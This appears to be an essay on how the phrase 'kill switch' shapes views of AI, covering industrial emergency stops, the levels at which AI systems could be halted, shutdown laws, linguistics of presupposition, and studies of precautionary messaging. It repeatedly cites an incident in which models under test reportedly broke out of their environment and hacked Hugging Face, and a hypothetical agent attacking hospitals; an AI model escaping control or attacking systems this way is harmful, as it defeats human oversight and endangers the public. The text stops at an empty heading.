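# "Kill switch" language in the AI debate and how powerful it makes AI seem

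## What a kill switch is, in machines and in AI

A kill switch is a control that stops a machine or system at once in an emergency, even if doing so causes damage. Escalators, lawnmowers, petrol pumps and nuclear reactors all have one. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), politicians, companies, campaigners and journalists use the phrase more loosely, for several powers to stop an AI system that is doing serious harm. They used it often in 2026, after AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

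Some critics think the phrase "kill switch" makes present AI systems seem more capable and more dangerous than they are. Defenders answer that it describes a real need. Other critics think it makes AI seem easier to stop than it is. These people often mean different things by the phrase, partly because it has a fairly exact meaning for a machine tool but no exact meaning for AI.

### The emergency stop on a machine

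A kill switch aborts whatever a machine is doing as fast as possible, whereas an ordinary shutdown takes the machine through its steps in order and leaves it undamaged. Engineers call the industrial version an emergency stop. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for it from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as a function that serves to avert or reduce a hazard to people, machinery or work in progress, and that a single human action sets off. The standard requires the stop to work at all times and to override everything else the machine does, except protective functions such as releasing a trapped person. After someone presses the button, no start command may take effect until a person resets it, and the reset must not itself start the machine.

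ISO also requires emergency stops to be designed so that people can press them without first thinking about the consequences. An operator who has just seen a colleague's sleeve go into the rollers cannot be expected to follow a procedure, and the nearest person may be a visitor who has never used the machine. This explains the familiar design, which a European Commission document on emergency stop devices describes as a red push button on a yellow background, in clear view and within quick reach.

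Stopping a machine quickly can damage it. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* sorts stops into three categories, from Category 0, which cuts the power outright, to Category 2, which leaves it on. On a machine that holds a sheet of material under tension, a Category 0 stop may break the sheet and damage the equipment, so a gentler stop is better. Category 0 is still right in a fire. ISO includes damage to machinery among the things an emergency stop should prevent, but designers put preventing injury to people first and accept the damage when the two conflict. ISO also allows the stop to complement guards and other safeguards but not to replace them, and exempts machines whose risks an emergency stop would not reduce.

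The phrase had taken on new meanings well before anyone applied it to AI. Software makers use "kill switch" for a remote command that disables a program or a stolen phone, and California has required such a feature on smartphones since 2015. In 2010 some American media used the phrase for a legal power, with no device involved, when they called a Senate proposal for presidential emergency powers over the internet the "kill switch bill". One of its sponsors, Joe Lieberman, denied that it offered a kill switch.

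### Where to stop an AI system

The argument about AI kill switches mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and AI agents, which answer questions but also take actions such as running programs or using websites. A frontier model's developer runs many copies of it at once on chips in data centres. Customers use those copies over the internet, and many build agents and other products on them. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's September 2026 article for *Scientific American*, quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who contrasts AI with a factory, where one big switch shuts off all the machines. For AI, Nitzberg said, the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality."

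In November 2026 Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), set out the levels at which someone could step in, from chips and buildings to networks and software. Each level has what they call an intervention owner, the party with technical control over the switch, who need not be the developer of the AI. At each level the owner can act narrowly or broadly. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, arrange similar measures as a ladder and name who would have to act on each rung. Put together, the two accounts give roughly this picture:

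| Level | Who holds the control | What it stops | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software and credentials | The business running the agent, the developer or the cloud provider | One request or one agent, up to a company's whole account | The work those agents were doing |
| Model | The developer | One customer's access, or the model for everyone | Every product and workflow that relies on the model |
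| Network | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Traffic to one address, or to many | Other traffic on the same connections |
| Chips and data centre | The data-centre operator | One chip, or a whole building | Other customers' programs on the same hardware |
| Electricity | The utility, the grid operator or the government | All computing at a site, once backup power runs out | Everything else at the site |

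The narrowest of these switches are already on sale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account, and the software then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* gives the example of a financial agent that routes transactions improperly. The switch disables the agent and cuts its access to other software, with little effect on anything else, until staff have restored the last working configuration and investigated further.

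Withdrawing a whole model is a much larger step. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warned organisations to have a plan ready because a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world. A hard stop in a factory mainly harms the machine and its owner, while the sudden loss of a widely used model would harm customers who had no part in the emergency.

Cutting the electricity is the last step because, according to Colgan and colleagues, it is the least precise and the costliest. It may not work quickly either, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The same paper describes a case in which the developer, who might seem the obvious holder of a kill switch, has none. The developer licenses a frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and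 runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence covers what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the running agent, so the developer can do nothing directly if the agent starts breaking into hospitals and utilities.

Feldgoise and colleagues want whoever orders a shutdown to find out where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. These are sensible questions, but they require the person at the button to weigh effects, which ISO wants to avoid. OpenAI has moved partway back towards ISO's principle. Its monitoring system alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and according to Axios, they must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

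### Four powers under one name

So far "kill switch" has meant a shutdown capability, the technical ability of a developer or operator to slow, suspend or stop an AI system. People also use it for shutdown authority, a government's legal power to order someone to do so. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, covers both. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie distinguishes the duty on companies to maintain the technical means from the federal power to require their use. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, asks for company switches, which it compares to the off-buttons on factory equipment, and for government switches that would let a regulator stop several companies' systems at once. A proposed amendment to a British cybersecurity bill concerns authority. According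 to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, the amendment would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system, or of a data centre running one, if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the technology was compromised and likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or harm human life.

Legal authority to order a shutdown does not guarantee the technical ability to carry it out, or the reverse. A government with all the legal power it wants may order a developer to stop copies that the developer can't reach because they run on somebody else's hardware. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, pointed out to Hall that a company able to stop its model may still decline to, since it would lose money and fall behind competitors. Campaigners for shutdown authority have a fair argument here, because only legal authority can compel an unwilling company.

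A third use of "kill switch", or the similar term "off switch", concerns models that do not exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to threaten human survival, uses "off switch" for humanity's ability to monitor and restrict AI development. Using that switch would halt work on new and more capable models. It would not necessarily affect models already in service, and an emergency stop on those models would not prevent the development of new ones.

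A kill switch can also be built into the chips that run AI. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a 2024 proposal in which each AI chip would carry a co-processor holding a cryptographic certificate, in effect a licence to run. A regulator would have to renew the licence periodically and could revoke it remotely. Nitzberg suggested a stricter version to Hall, in which every data-centre chip stops working unless it receives a signal each minute. Remote disabling can serve as a means to any of the other purposes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists "chip kill-switches" among data-centre controls that could support a halt to development, while an official might use the same mechanism to stop a runaway agent already in service. But hackers who gained control of the licences could also shut down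 the chips.

The phrase also has uses beyond these four. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applies "kill switch" to Washington's power to cut Europeans off from American chips, software and models, which has nothing to do with AI misbehaving. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill switches but leave unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that is justified. The complaint seems right, and the vagueness affects how powerful AI sounds. Someone who hears only "AI needs a kill switch" cannot tell whether the speaker means a firm's ability to freeze a faulty payments agent, which is a mundane feature of office software, or a system in which every advanced chip stops working unless a regulator keeps it running, which suggests that people are afraid of something.

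### Perceived power and the critics' argument

The claim that a phrase makes AI "seem powerful" is also too vague to test, so this section defines perceived power as what people believe about four things: what a system can do, how much harm it can cause, how far it acts on its own, and how hard it is to stop. A system can rate high on some of these and low on others. WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, was a simple program that could do few things, but it caused great harm, spread without anyone steering it, and was hard to contain until a researcher set off a kill switch in its code. Similarly, someone who learns that an AI system has a kill switch might start to see it as both more harmful and easier to stop, and neither "more powerful" nor "less powerful" would describe that change well.

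No single critic makes the whole case against the phrase, but several make parts of it. Sinha (2026) wrote *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* after President Trump urged the United Nations to say "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, and argues that the terms people use for AI "actively distort our cognitive understanding, misdirect public concern" and derail law and policy. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen make a similar argument about kill switches specifically in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They trace the proposals to science-fiction scenarios of rogue AI and conclude that good science fiction makes bad policy. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, blames self-serving hype about the Hugging Face break-in for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill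 us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology as extraordinarily powerful.

Put in order, the argument has four premises:

1. The phrase "kill switch" invites listeners to infer that AI systems have great power.
2. That inference changes what listeners believe, so that perceived power rises.
3. The resulting belief exceeds the facts about AI systems.
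4. Those who use the phrase gain from this.

Each premise could fail while the others hold. Listeners might notice what a speaker is hinting at but discount it, as people do with advertising, so that the hint changes no one's mind. If people had been underrating AI, the phrase might raise their estimate of its power and make that estimate more accurate. The premise about the facts also depends most on the date, since a belief that overstated the power of AI systems in 2023 may describe those of December 2026 quite well.

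Critics use the premise about gain to explain people's motives for using the phrase. If the first three premises are true, the phrase misleads the public even when everyone who uses it is sincere and gains nothing from it. If any of them is false, proof that a company profits from talk of kill switches would not make the argument sound, because a company can also profit from an accurate description.

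## What a listener can infer from a call for a kill switch

The critics' first premise is that the phrase "kill switch" invites listeners to infer that AI systems have great power. Someone can ask for a kill switch without mentioning power, so any such inference must draw on more than what the speaker states. Philosophers of language describe two main ways people convey more than they state: presupposition and implicature. A speaker can take back an implicature much more easily than a presupposition, so it matters which one the inference comes from.

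### Presupposition and implicature

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, and it usually survives when someone denies the sentence or turns it into a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) uses the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts." That sentence, its denial ("It isn't the knave that stole the tarts") and the question "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" all take for granted that somebody stole the tarts. Only the original sentence implies that the knave did something illegal, so that is part of what the speaker asserts. Checking what survives a denial is called the negation test. The encyclopedia recommends trying questions and "maybe" sentences too, because some inferences survive denial but not these other changes. In *NOPE* (2021), a collection of presuppositions from naturally occurring English, people generally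 drew the same inference from a sentence and its denial, though their judgements varied with the context.

Listeners often learn something new from a presupposition. If a colleague mentions "Fred's sister", you conclude that Fred has a sister and the conversation moves on. Philosophers call this accommodation, and it works only when the new information is not contentious or surprising. *Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them* (Thoma, Becker and Kißler, 2023) bases the claim in its title on tests of advertisements and political statements. A presupposition about AI might therefore persuade people better than an open claim, if they accommodate it.

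An implicature is something a listener infers from a speaker's choice to say a thing, though the words do not state it. The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He imagined someone asking how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and being told that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener wonders why anyone would mention prison, and may conclude that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are crooks. Grice argued that we expect each other's remarks to be true, relevant, clear and as informative as the conversation requires, and that when a remark seems to fall short, we look for something the speaker might believe that would make it reasonable.

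Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do, but the speaker can add "indeed, all do". By contrast, "It's the knave that stole the tarts, but there is no knave" makes no sense.

Grice's theory accounts for real implicatures but also predicts ones that nobody draws, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* explains. The reasoning that leads a listener from "some athletes smoke" to "not all do" should also lead to "it is false that several do", but people don't infer that. Analyzing the meaning of a call for a kill switch can therefore show which inferences are available to listeners, but not how many listeners draw them.

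### Four sentences about one model

The table applies these ideas to four invented sentences about the same model and sorts what each sentence conveys by the four parts of perceived power. All four sentences also presuppose that the model exists, but that isn't relevant here.

| Sentence | What the model can do | How much harm it can cause | How far it acts on its own | How hard it is to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
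| "This model needs a kill switch." | Nothing definite | Stated, in effect: some harm. Suggested: serious harm | Suggested: it may carry on when people want it to stop | Suggested: it has no such switch now, and one would work |
| "This model has a kill switch." | Nothing definite | Suggested: somebody foresaw serious harm | Suggested, weakly: somebody may have to interrupt it | Stated: there is a means of stopping it at once |
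| "This model ignored its kill switch." | Suggested: it can get round controls | Suggested: somebody saw or feared harm | Presupposed, if "ignored" is literal: it can notice things | Presupposed: it had a switch. Stated: the switch did not stop it |
| "There is no kill switch for this model." | Nothing definite | Suggested: it is dangerous enough to need one | Nothing definite | Stated: it has no emergency stop. Suggested: nobody can stop it |

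Someone who says "This model needs a kill switch" all but says that the model could cause harm. An emergency stop has a purpose only where there could be an emergency, so it would be close to a contradiction to add "but nothing it does could ever hurt anyone or damage anything". The danger is not a presupposition, though, because it does not survive denial. A person who says "This model doesn't need a kill switch" may well mean that the model is harmless. The original statement also leaves open how much harm the model could do. Listeners may gather that the model has no kill switch at present, but the speaker can cancel that inference by adding "and it has one", just as people can say that cars need brakes while knowing that cars have them.

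"This model has a kill switch" works more like a story in LibreTexts' *Sometimes we mean more than we say*. A ship's captain writes in the logbook that his mate is drunk. The mate reads this and writes in revenge, "Today, 14th October, the captain is not drunk." The entry is true, but readers will conclude that the captain is usually drunk. Similarly, a company that announces a kill switch reports a safety feature but may leave people wondering what it is for. What people infer depends largely on where the sentence appears. In a list of technical specifications, a kill switch is one more feature and needs no explanation, and in answer to a worried customer, the sentence may simply reassure.

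"This model ignored its kill switch" is the only one of the four with a presupposition that matters. The word "its" presupposes that the model had a kill switch, and this survives in the question "Did this model ignore its kill switch?" Most listeners would accommodate it without a thought. "Ignored" may carry a more troublesome presupposition, since only something that can notice a signal can literally ignore it. The encyclopedia's list of expressions that trigger presuppositions includes words that apply only to certain kinds of thing, such as "bachelor", which presupposes that the person is an adult man. If "ignored" is such a word, even "The model did not ignore its kill switch" presupposes that the model can notice and disregard things. However, people also say that a printer ignored a command without crediting the printer with a mind.

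The same event could also be reported as "The kill switch failed to stop the model", which directs attention to the switch and whoever built it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises Johnson and Verdicchio's argument that people should count the humans involved as part of an AI system. They warn that people debating AI risk can mistake human autonomy, which drives technological harm, for machine autonomy. A model might keep running because it had found a way round the switch, or because an engineer had connected the switch to the wrong server. "Ignored" suggests the first explanation, so a reporter who doesn't know which happened should avoid the word.

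Finally, a listener who hears "There is no kill switch for this model" may infer that people expected the model to have one, and hence that it is the sort of thing that ought to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), people typically use a negative sentence to deny something that somebody has said or might think. "The whale is not a fish" is easier to understand than "The whale is not a bird" because people do mistake whales for fish. If a man says out of the blue that his wife is not pregnant, his listeners will wonder who thought she was. "There is no kill switch for this calculator" sounds strange because nobody would expect a calculator to have one.

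The sentence can also lead a listener to conclude that nobody can stop the model, which is a much stronger claim. A model with no emergency stop may still have an ordinary shutdown procedure that takes an hour. Or the speaker may mean that stopping the model requires several measures by several companies, so no single control could be called a kill switch.

In the column on what the model can do, only the sentence about ignoring the switch suggests an ability. None of the sentences states or presupposes that the model is intelligent, skilled or versatile. If the phrase makes AI seem powerful, its wording does so mainly by suggesting that AI could cause harm and be hard to stop. Critics who think the phrase makes AI seem cleverer than it is would have to attribute that impression to something other than its wording.

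### Treadmills, lawnmowers and runaway boats

Many ordinary machines have emergency stops. A treadmill often has a safety key that clips to the runner's clothes and stops the belt if the runner falls. Since 1982, every walk-behind lawnmower sold in the United States has had a control that stops the blades within three seconds of the user letting go. Nobody thinks treadmills or lawnmowers are powerful because of these stops, so a kill switch shouldn't make a chatbot seem powerful either. Ted Lieu, the congressman behind the AI Kill Switch Act, has drawn a similar comparison with jet skis.

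Motorboats strengthen the objection. If the driver lets go of the wheel and falls out, the force of the propeller can turn the boat sharply, and it may then circle at speed and hit the driver repeatedly. Boaters call this the circle of death, and wear a cord, known as a "kill switch" or "kill cord", that cuts the engine if they go overboard. The boat can kill with nobody in control, and a swimmer can't easily stop it, yet people don't think it is clever or wants to hit anyone.

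This seems to me to refute the simplest version of the critics' premise, that the phrase by itself makes a thing sound powerful. But the lawnmower example also shows that people infer danger from an emergency stop, or would if they didn't already know about the danger. They know what the blades can do to a foot, so the switch doesn't change their estimate of the danger, whereas a listener who knows little about AI has no such estimate. Both nuclear reactors and treadmills have emergency stops, and the listener can't tell from the phrase which of them an AI model resembles.

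The most plausible reason AI might differ is therefore that it is unfamiliar. A listener who hears that a treadmill needs a kill switch can picture the accident, but one who hears the same about an AI model has to guess whether the accident would be a batch of wrong invoices, a break-in at a hospital or the end of humanity. The listener might reasonably take the speaker's concern as evidence that it would be serious. Experiments can test whether people actually react to precautions this way.

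The word "kill" may lead a listener to think of an AI as alive. Engineers have talked about killing engines for so long that the word no longer suggests death, much as a computer "virus" no longer makes people think of biology. But a machine that holds conversations resembles something that could be alive, so the word could regain its literal meaning. A few writers already use it literally. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) asks whether the law could require a shutdown mechanism in future AI systems that counted as persons. It uses "off-switch" for a reversible suspension, which preserves the system's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its current state, and "kill-switch" for permanent deletion. An engineer would find this odd, since people can reset an emergency stop and restart the machine. But a listener with no engineering background could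 easily understand "kill switch" as the paper does, and imagine a creature that people may have to put to death.

Fiction can shape what a listener infers from a call for an AI kill switch. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the writer Annalee Newitz complained that Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics have become almost dogma in both science fiction and AI research. Newitz said people treat the laws as a framework for building human-equivalent intelligences that would not rebel against us or try to kill us. The third law requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two, so readers of Asimov have already met a machine with a reason to avoid being switched off. Other machines with kill switches, such as treadmills, have no comparable body of stories. Someone who has absorbed stories like Asimov's may imagine an AI rebelling even if the speaker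 never suggests it, while someone who hasn't may think of a fuse box.

Often the speaker also suggests that the AI might rebel, by using "rogue" or "resist" in the same sentence. "We need insurance in case the AI goes rogue" conveys that the AI might act against its operators' wishes, even though it doesn't mention a kill switch. "We need a kill switch in case the AI sends out the wrong invoices" doesn't convey this. The title of the Brown University white paper, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, sounds as alarming as any mention of a kill switch. Critics who collect frightening sentences about kill switches may therefore be blaming the phrase for the effect of the words around it.

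*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that metaphors such as "alien intelligence" can mislead the public and even scientists, and that people should describe AI in more precise and deflationary terms. It uses "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to hear an understanding mind behind fluent text, as people see faces in clouds, but accepts that preventing this does not require banning every mental word. This broader complaint about human-like language fairly applies to neighbouring terms such as "rogue" and "resist". It applies less to "kill switch", because people speak of killing engines as well as animals. Even for openly human-like wording, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that any immediate effects on opinion were modest.

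### One switch for many systems

Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that talk of a single kill switch is "reductive" because AI involves a complex web of interconnected technologies. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, prefers to speak of an "ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and adds that these actions depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond.

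Baker's objection partly conflicts with the complaint that the phrase exaggerates AI's power. A listener who pictures one big switch will probably think AI is easier to stop than it is, and so less powerful in that respect. But the same picture may also encourage people to think of AI as one big machine. Thousands of separate programs that different companies run for different purposes have no common switch or common will. "The AI" that someone might have to switch off sounds more formidable than a payments agent at one bank and a customer-service bot at another.

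The question "Who should control the AI kill switch?" contains a definite description, "the AI kill switch", which philosophers standardly take to presuppose that exactly one such thing exists. Someone who says "We need a kill switch" is not committed to there being only one. A reader of the question may start weighing whether a president or a chief executive should control the switch without noticing that no such switch exists. A writer can fix the question by asking instead who should be able to stop which systems.

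How far the objection holds depends on the scale of the emergency. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial to build, since "You literally unplug a cable." He thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but described a worldwide cut-off as almost impossible. "Kill switch" may therefore be a fair description for a model on one company's servers, but it is a bad one for copies spread across many companies and countries, for the reason Baker gives. Defenders of the AI Kill Switch Act can also point out that the bill refers to a single switch only in its title. The text would require developers to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products.

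### Other words for stopping an AI system

If the phrase "kill switch" misleads people, Grice's theory suggests that replacing it will only partly help. Grice observed that an implicature usually depends on what a speaker says and not on the choice of words, so a paraphrase will usually carry it too. A listener who infers danger from a call for a "kill switch" because the speaker wants a way to stop AI in an emergency will infer the same from a call for an "emergency stop". A new phrase can remove only what the old wording added, such as the association of "kill" with living things.

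"Off switch" removes that association and sounds familiar, because lamps and radios have one. But "This model needs an off switch" may be the more alarming sentence, because almost every appliance can be turned off and a listener may infer that this model can't be. The term also doesn't suggest an emergency, and listeners may confuse it with MIRI's "off switch" for AI development.

"Brake" suggests a vehicle with a driver, who slows down or stops and then drives on. The word suits a developer's limits on how fast a model can work or how many customers can use it, but it would be a poor name for cutting the power to a data centre. It implies that a human is involved and makes the action sound routine. But it also suggests that the system is moving fast, and people may take "a brake on AI" to mean slower research.

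"Suspend the service" is the calmest of the three. It presents the model as a service that a company provides to customers and can resume later, without suggesting that the machine has a will of its own. But it can be too calm, because suspending a service doesn't affect copies outside the developer's control.

A writer who wants to control what readers infer will do better to change what the sentence says than to replace one noun with another. Suppose a bank manager says of the model behind the bank's payments agent, "This model needs a kill switch." She could instead say, "The bank must be able to suspend its payments agent within a minute, as it can today, in case a software fault sends customers' money to the wrong accounts." "Suspend" removes the suggestion of a living thing and of permanent destruction. By naming the bank and the agent, she makes clear that she doesn't mean one switch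 for every copy of the model. She also specifies the harm, misdirected payments, and attributes it to a software fault, which rules out rebellion. "As it can today" keeps readers from inferring that nobody can stop the agent now. Readers will still infer, correctly, that the agent could lose people's money.

The rewrite is much longer, which is one reason headline writers will keep the old phrase. It is also misleading if the facts are more alarming than its wording suggests. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a careful writer might have said, "OpenAI must be able to stop every copy of a model it is testing within a minute, because models under test have already broken out and hacked another company." That sentence names the operator, the systems and the harm, and it avoids both "kill" and "rogue". It is still more frightening than "This model needs a kill switch" because it describes a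 break-in that happened.

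## Whether announced precautions make a danger seem greater

A listener who knows little about AI may take a call for a kill switch as a sign that something serious could go wrong. Researchers have studied this kind of inference since 2003, with mobile phones as the test case. Phones and their masts emit radio waves. Most health authorities see no convincing evidence that these waves harm people below the recommended exposure limits, but some uncertainty remains, so many suggest simple measures such as using a headset. This advice is precautionary information, a message about measures taken or advised against a possible but unproven danger. Policymakers hoped that precautions would calm the public.

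### The Innsbruck experiments

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether precautions make people worry less, because they come to trust those who manage the risk, or worry more, because they take the precautions as a sign that the danger is real.

In October 2003 the researchers gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck, in Austria, one of eight short texts about "electrosmog", a popular name for this radiation. Everyone read that there was a widespread debate about its risks, and that an international commission considered the current exposure limits adequate. Two of the eight texts mentioned no precaution. Each of the others added one sentence about a precaution:

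- The commission recommended keeping exposure from mobile phones as low as possible.
- Many local communities demanded that nobody put masts near places such as schools and hospitals.
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in areas where people spend long periods.

Half the texts also mentioned scientists who doubted that current protection was sufficient.

People then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog, from 1 to 7. Those who had read about a precaution felt more threatened (F(3,238) = 3.95, p = 0.009). The effect was small. Going by the published test statistics, which precaution people read about, if any, accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The demand about masts and the Swiss limits each raised ratings significantly, and the advice to minimise exposure fell just short of significance (p = 0.074). The groups had given similar ratings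 to six other risks, such as smoking and nuclear power, before they read anything, so the result probably wasn't due to one group happening to contain more worriers.

A government had already adopted the Swiss limits, while the local communities were only demanding a precaution. This is roughly the difference between "This model has a kill switch" and "This model needs a kill switch". The two texts produced similar ratings, although groups of about 60 people are too small to reveal a modest difference.

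The sentence about scientists' doubts had no detectable effect, even though such doubts are the reason for taking precautions. Wiedemann and Schütz suspected that the sentence was too weak. People may also pay more attention to what others do about a danger than to what experts say about it.

The second experiment, in March 2004, tested a different kind of precaution on 84 people from the same university. Some participants read that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts go. They did not feel significantly more threatened than the others, though their average was slightly higher, which Wiedemann and Schütz note is in the same direction as their first result. Weinhold (2005), in *A Precautionary Tale*, a news item in the same journal, reported that the effect did not appear, which is the safer reading. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect like the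 first one. There is also good reason to expect a weaker effect, because consulting residents doesn't reduce anyone's exposure and so gives little indication that exposure is harmful. The people who read about consultation did have less trust in public health protection (p = 0.021), which is the opposite of what we would expect if precautions reassured people.

### Larger samples and smaller effects

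In a follow-up experiment, reported in *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006) again found that precautions could raise concern and did not improve trust.

The results became less clear when the research expanded to nine countries. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) compared five versions of the information about precautions, two ways of framing it, and two orders in which people rated phones and masts. The results differed between countries and gave "only partial support" to the prediction that precautions raise perceived risk. Nothing in the data suggested that precautions reduce concern.

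In the doctoral thesis *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, Böhmert (2018) pooled the experiments available by then, comparing only groups whose texts were identical except for the precautionary advice and including only texts that made clear that harm was unproven. Reading about precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.27) and that of masts by 0.18 (0.11 to 0.25). The estimate for this kind of radiation in general was similar, at 0.15, but could have been due to chance. On the seven-point scales used in this research, a standard deviation is typically about 1.5 points, so these effects amount to roughly a quarter of a point.

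Most of the early experiments used students or other convenient volunteers, but Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, surveyed 1,717 Australians, with quotas for age, gender and region. (Boehmert and Böhmert are the same person.) They also improved the question. Someone who rates the danger of phones may or may not be assuming the use of a headset, so the researchers asked how dangerous the radiation is during a call, how dangerous it is if the caller takes no precautions, and how dangerous it is if the caller takes suitable ones. The table gives the average answers, from 1 (not dangerous at all) to 7 (very dangerous).

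| What people read | Danger during a call | Danger without precautions | Danger with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.07 | 4.30 | 3.08 |
| A basic text about the safety of current limits | 4.21 | 4.51 | 3.19 |
| Basic text and precautions | 4.35 | 4.55 | 3.11 |
| Basic text, precautions and the motive for advising them | 4.20 | 4.49 | 3.01 |
| Basic text, precautions and why they work | 4.50 | 5.05 | 3.03 |
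| All of the above | 4.49 | 5.03 | 3.08 |

The original effect did not reappear. On all three questions, the differences between the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance. The authors suggest that the effect may exist only among students, or that asking about a phone call rather than about phones in general changed the result.

In two studies in Germany and Greece, tips for reducing one's own exposure to mobile-phone radiation affected answers to only one question. Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025), in *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, gave 1,448 people a basic text about the radiation, with or without the tips. Among Germans, the tips raised the rated danger of phones without precautions from 3.21 to 3.56. The Greek rise, from 4.40 to 4.64, could have been due to chance. The tips had no significant effect in either country on how worried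 people felt, the rated danger with precautions, or trust in the authorities when the researchers allowed only for gender.

Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, found much the same with 2,169 people. Reading simple advice about precautions raised people's rating of the danger without precautions from 3.90 to 4.26, or 0.27 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on the other measures of risk or on trust. It also made people more confident that they could reduce their exposure. The difference between countries was much larger than the effect of the advice, with Greeks rating the danger without precautions nearly 1.6 points higher than Germans did.

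### Why a precaution might raise concern

Wiedemann and Schütz proposed the simplest explanation, that people treat a precaution as a cue that there is danger. It can be reasonable to infer this. Precautions require money and effort, and people take them more often against real dangers than imaginary ones, so learning of one should make a danger somewhat more credible to anyone who knows little else about it. Distrust can strengthen the inference. Boehmert and colleagues quote a member of a British focus group who had heard about the government's advice on phones: "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on."

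Another explanation is that the messages seem to contradict themselves, since they say the exposure limits are safe but also suggest using a headset. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues, 2018) describes how this could produce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. People could relieve the discomfort by deciding that the limits aren't safe.

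Under either explanation, explaining better why the authorities advise precautions should reduce concern. The Australian survey tested this with a paragraph saying that the authorities only wanted to give people who were already worried a way to reduce their exposure. This should have weakened any evidence of danger that people saw in the advice and removed the contradiction. Respondents rated the danger during a call at 4.20 with the paragraph and 4.35 without it, which is not a significant difference. However, the test was weak because precautions had not clearly raised concern in this survey, so there was little for the paragraph to undo. The researchers also didn't check whether readers found the longer message more consistent.

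In the 2026 study, one group read the simple advice together with an explanation of the difference between prevention, which deals with known risks, and precaution, which deals with unproven ones. The explanation did not lower concern. This group was significantly more worried than people who had read only the basic text (3.61 against 3.31), though not significantly more than those who had read the simple advice. People also rated the texts with precautions as more consistent than the basic text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sense of contradiction causes the concern, at least for advice of this kind.

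The other attempt in the Australian survey, a longer passage explaining why the precautions work, backfired. It said that radiation weakens quickly with distance and that people get more of it from their own phones than from masts. Readers became more confident in the precautions, as the researchers intended, but their rating of the danger without precautions rose from 4.55 to 5.05. Explaining how a safety measure works usually means describing what it protects against. For example, an engineer has to describe a runaway AI agent before explaining how a kill switch stops it.

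### Rival explanations

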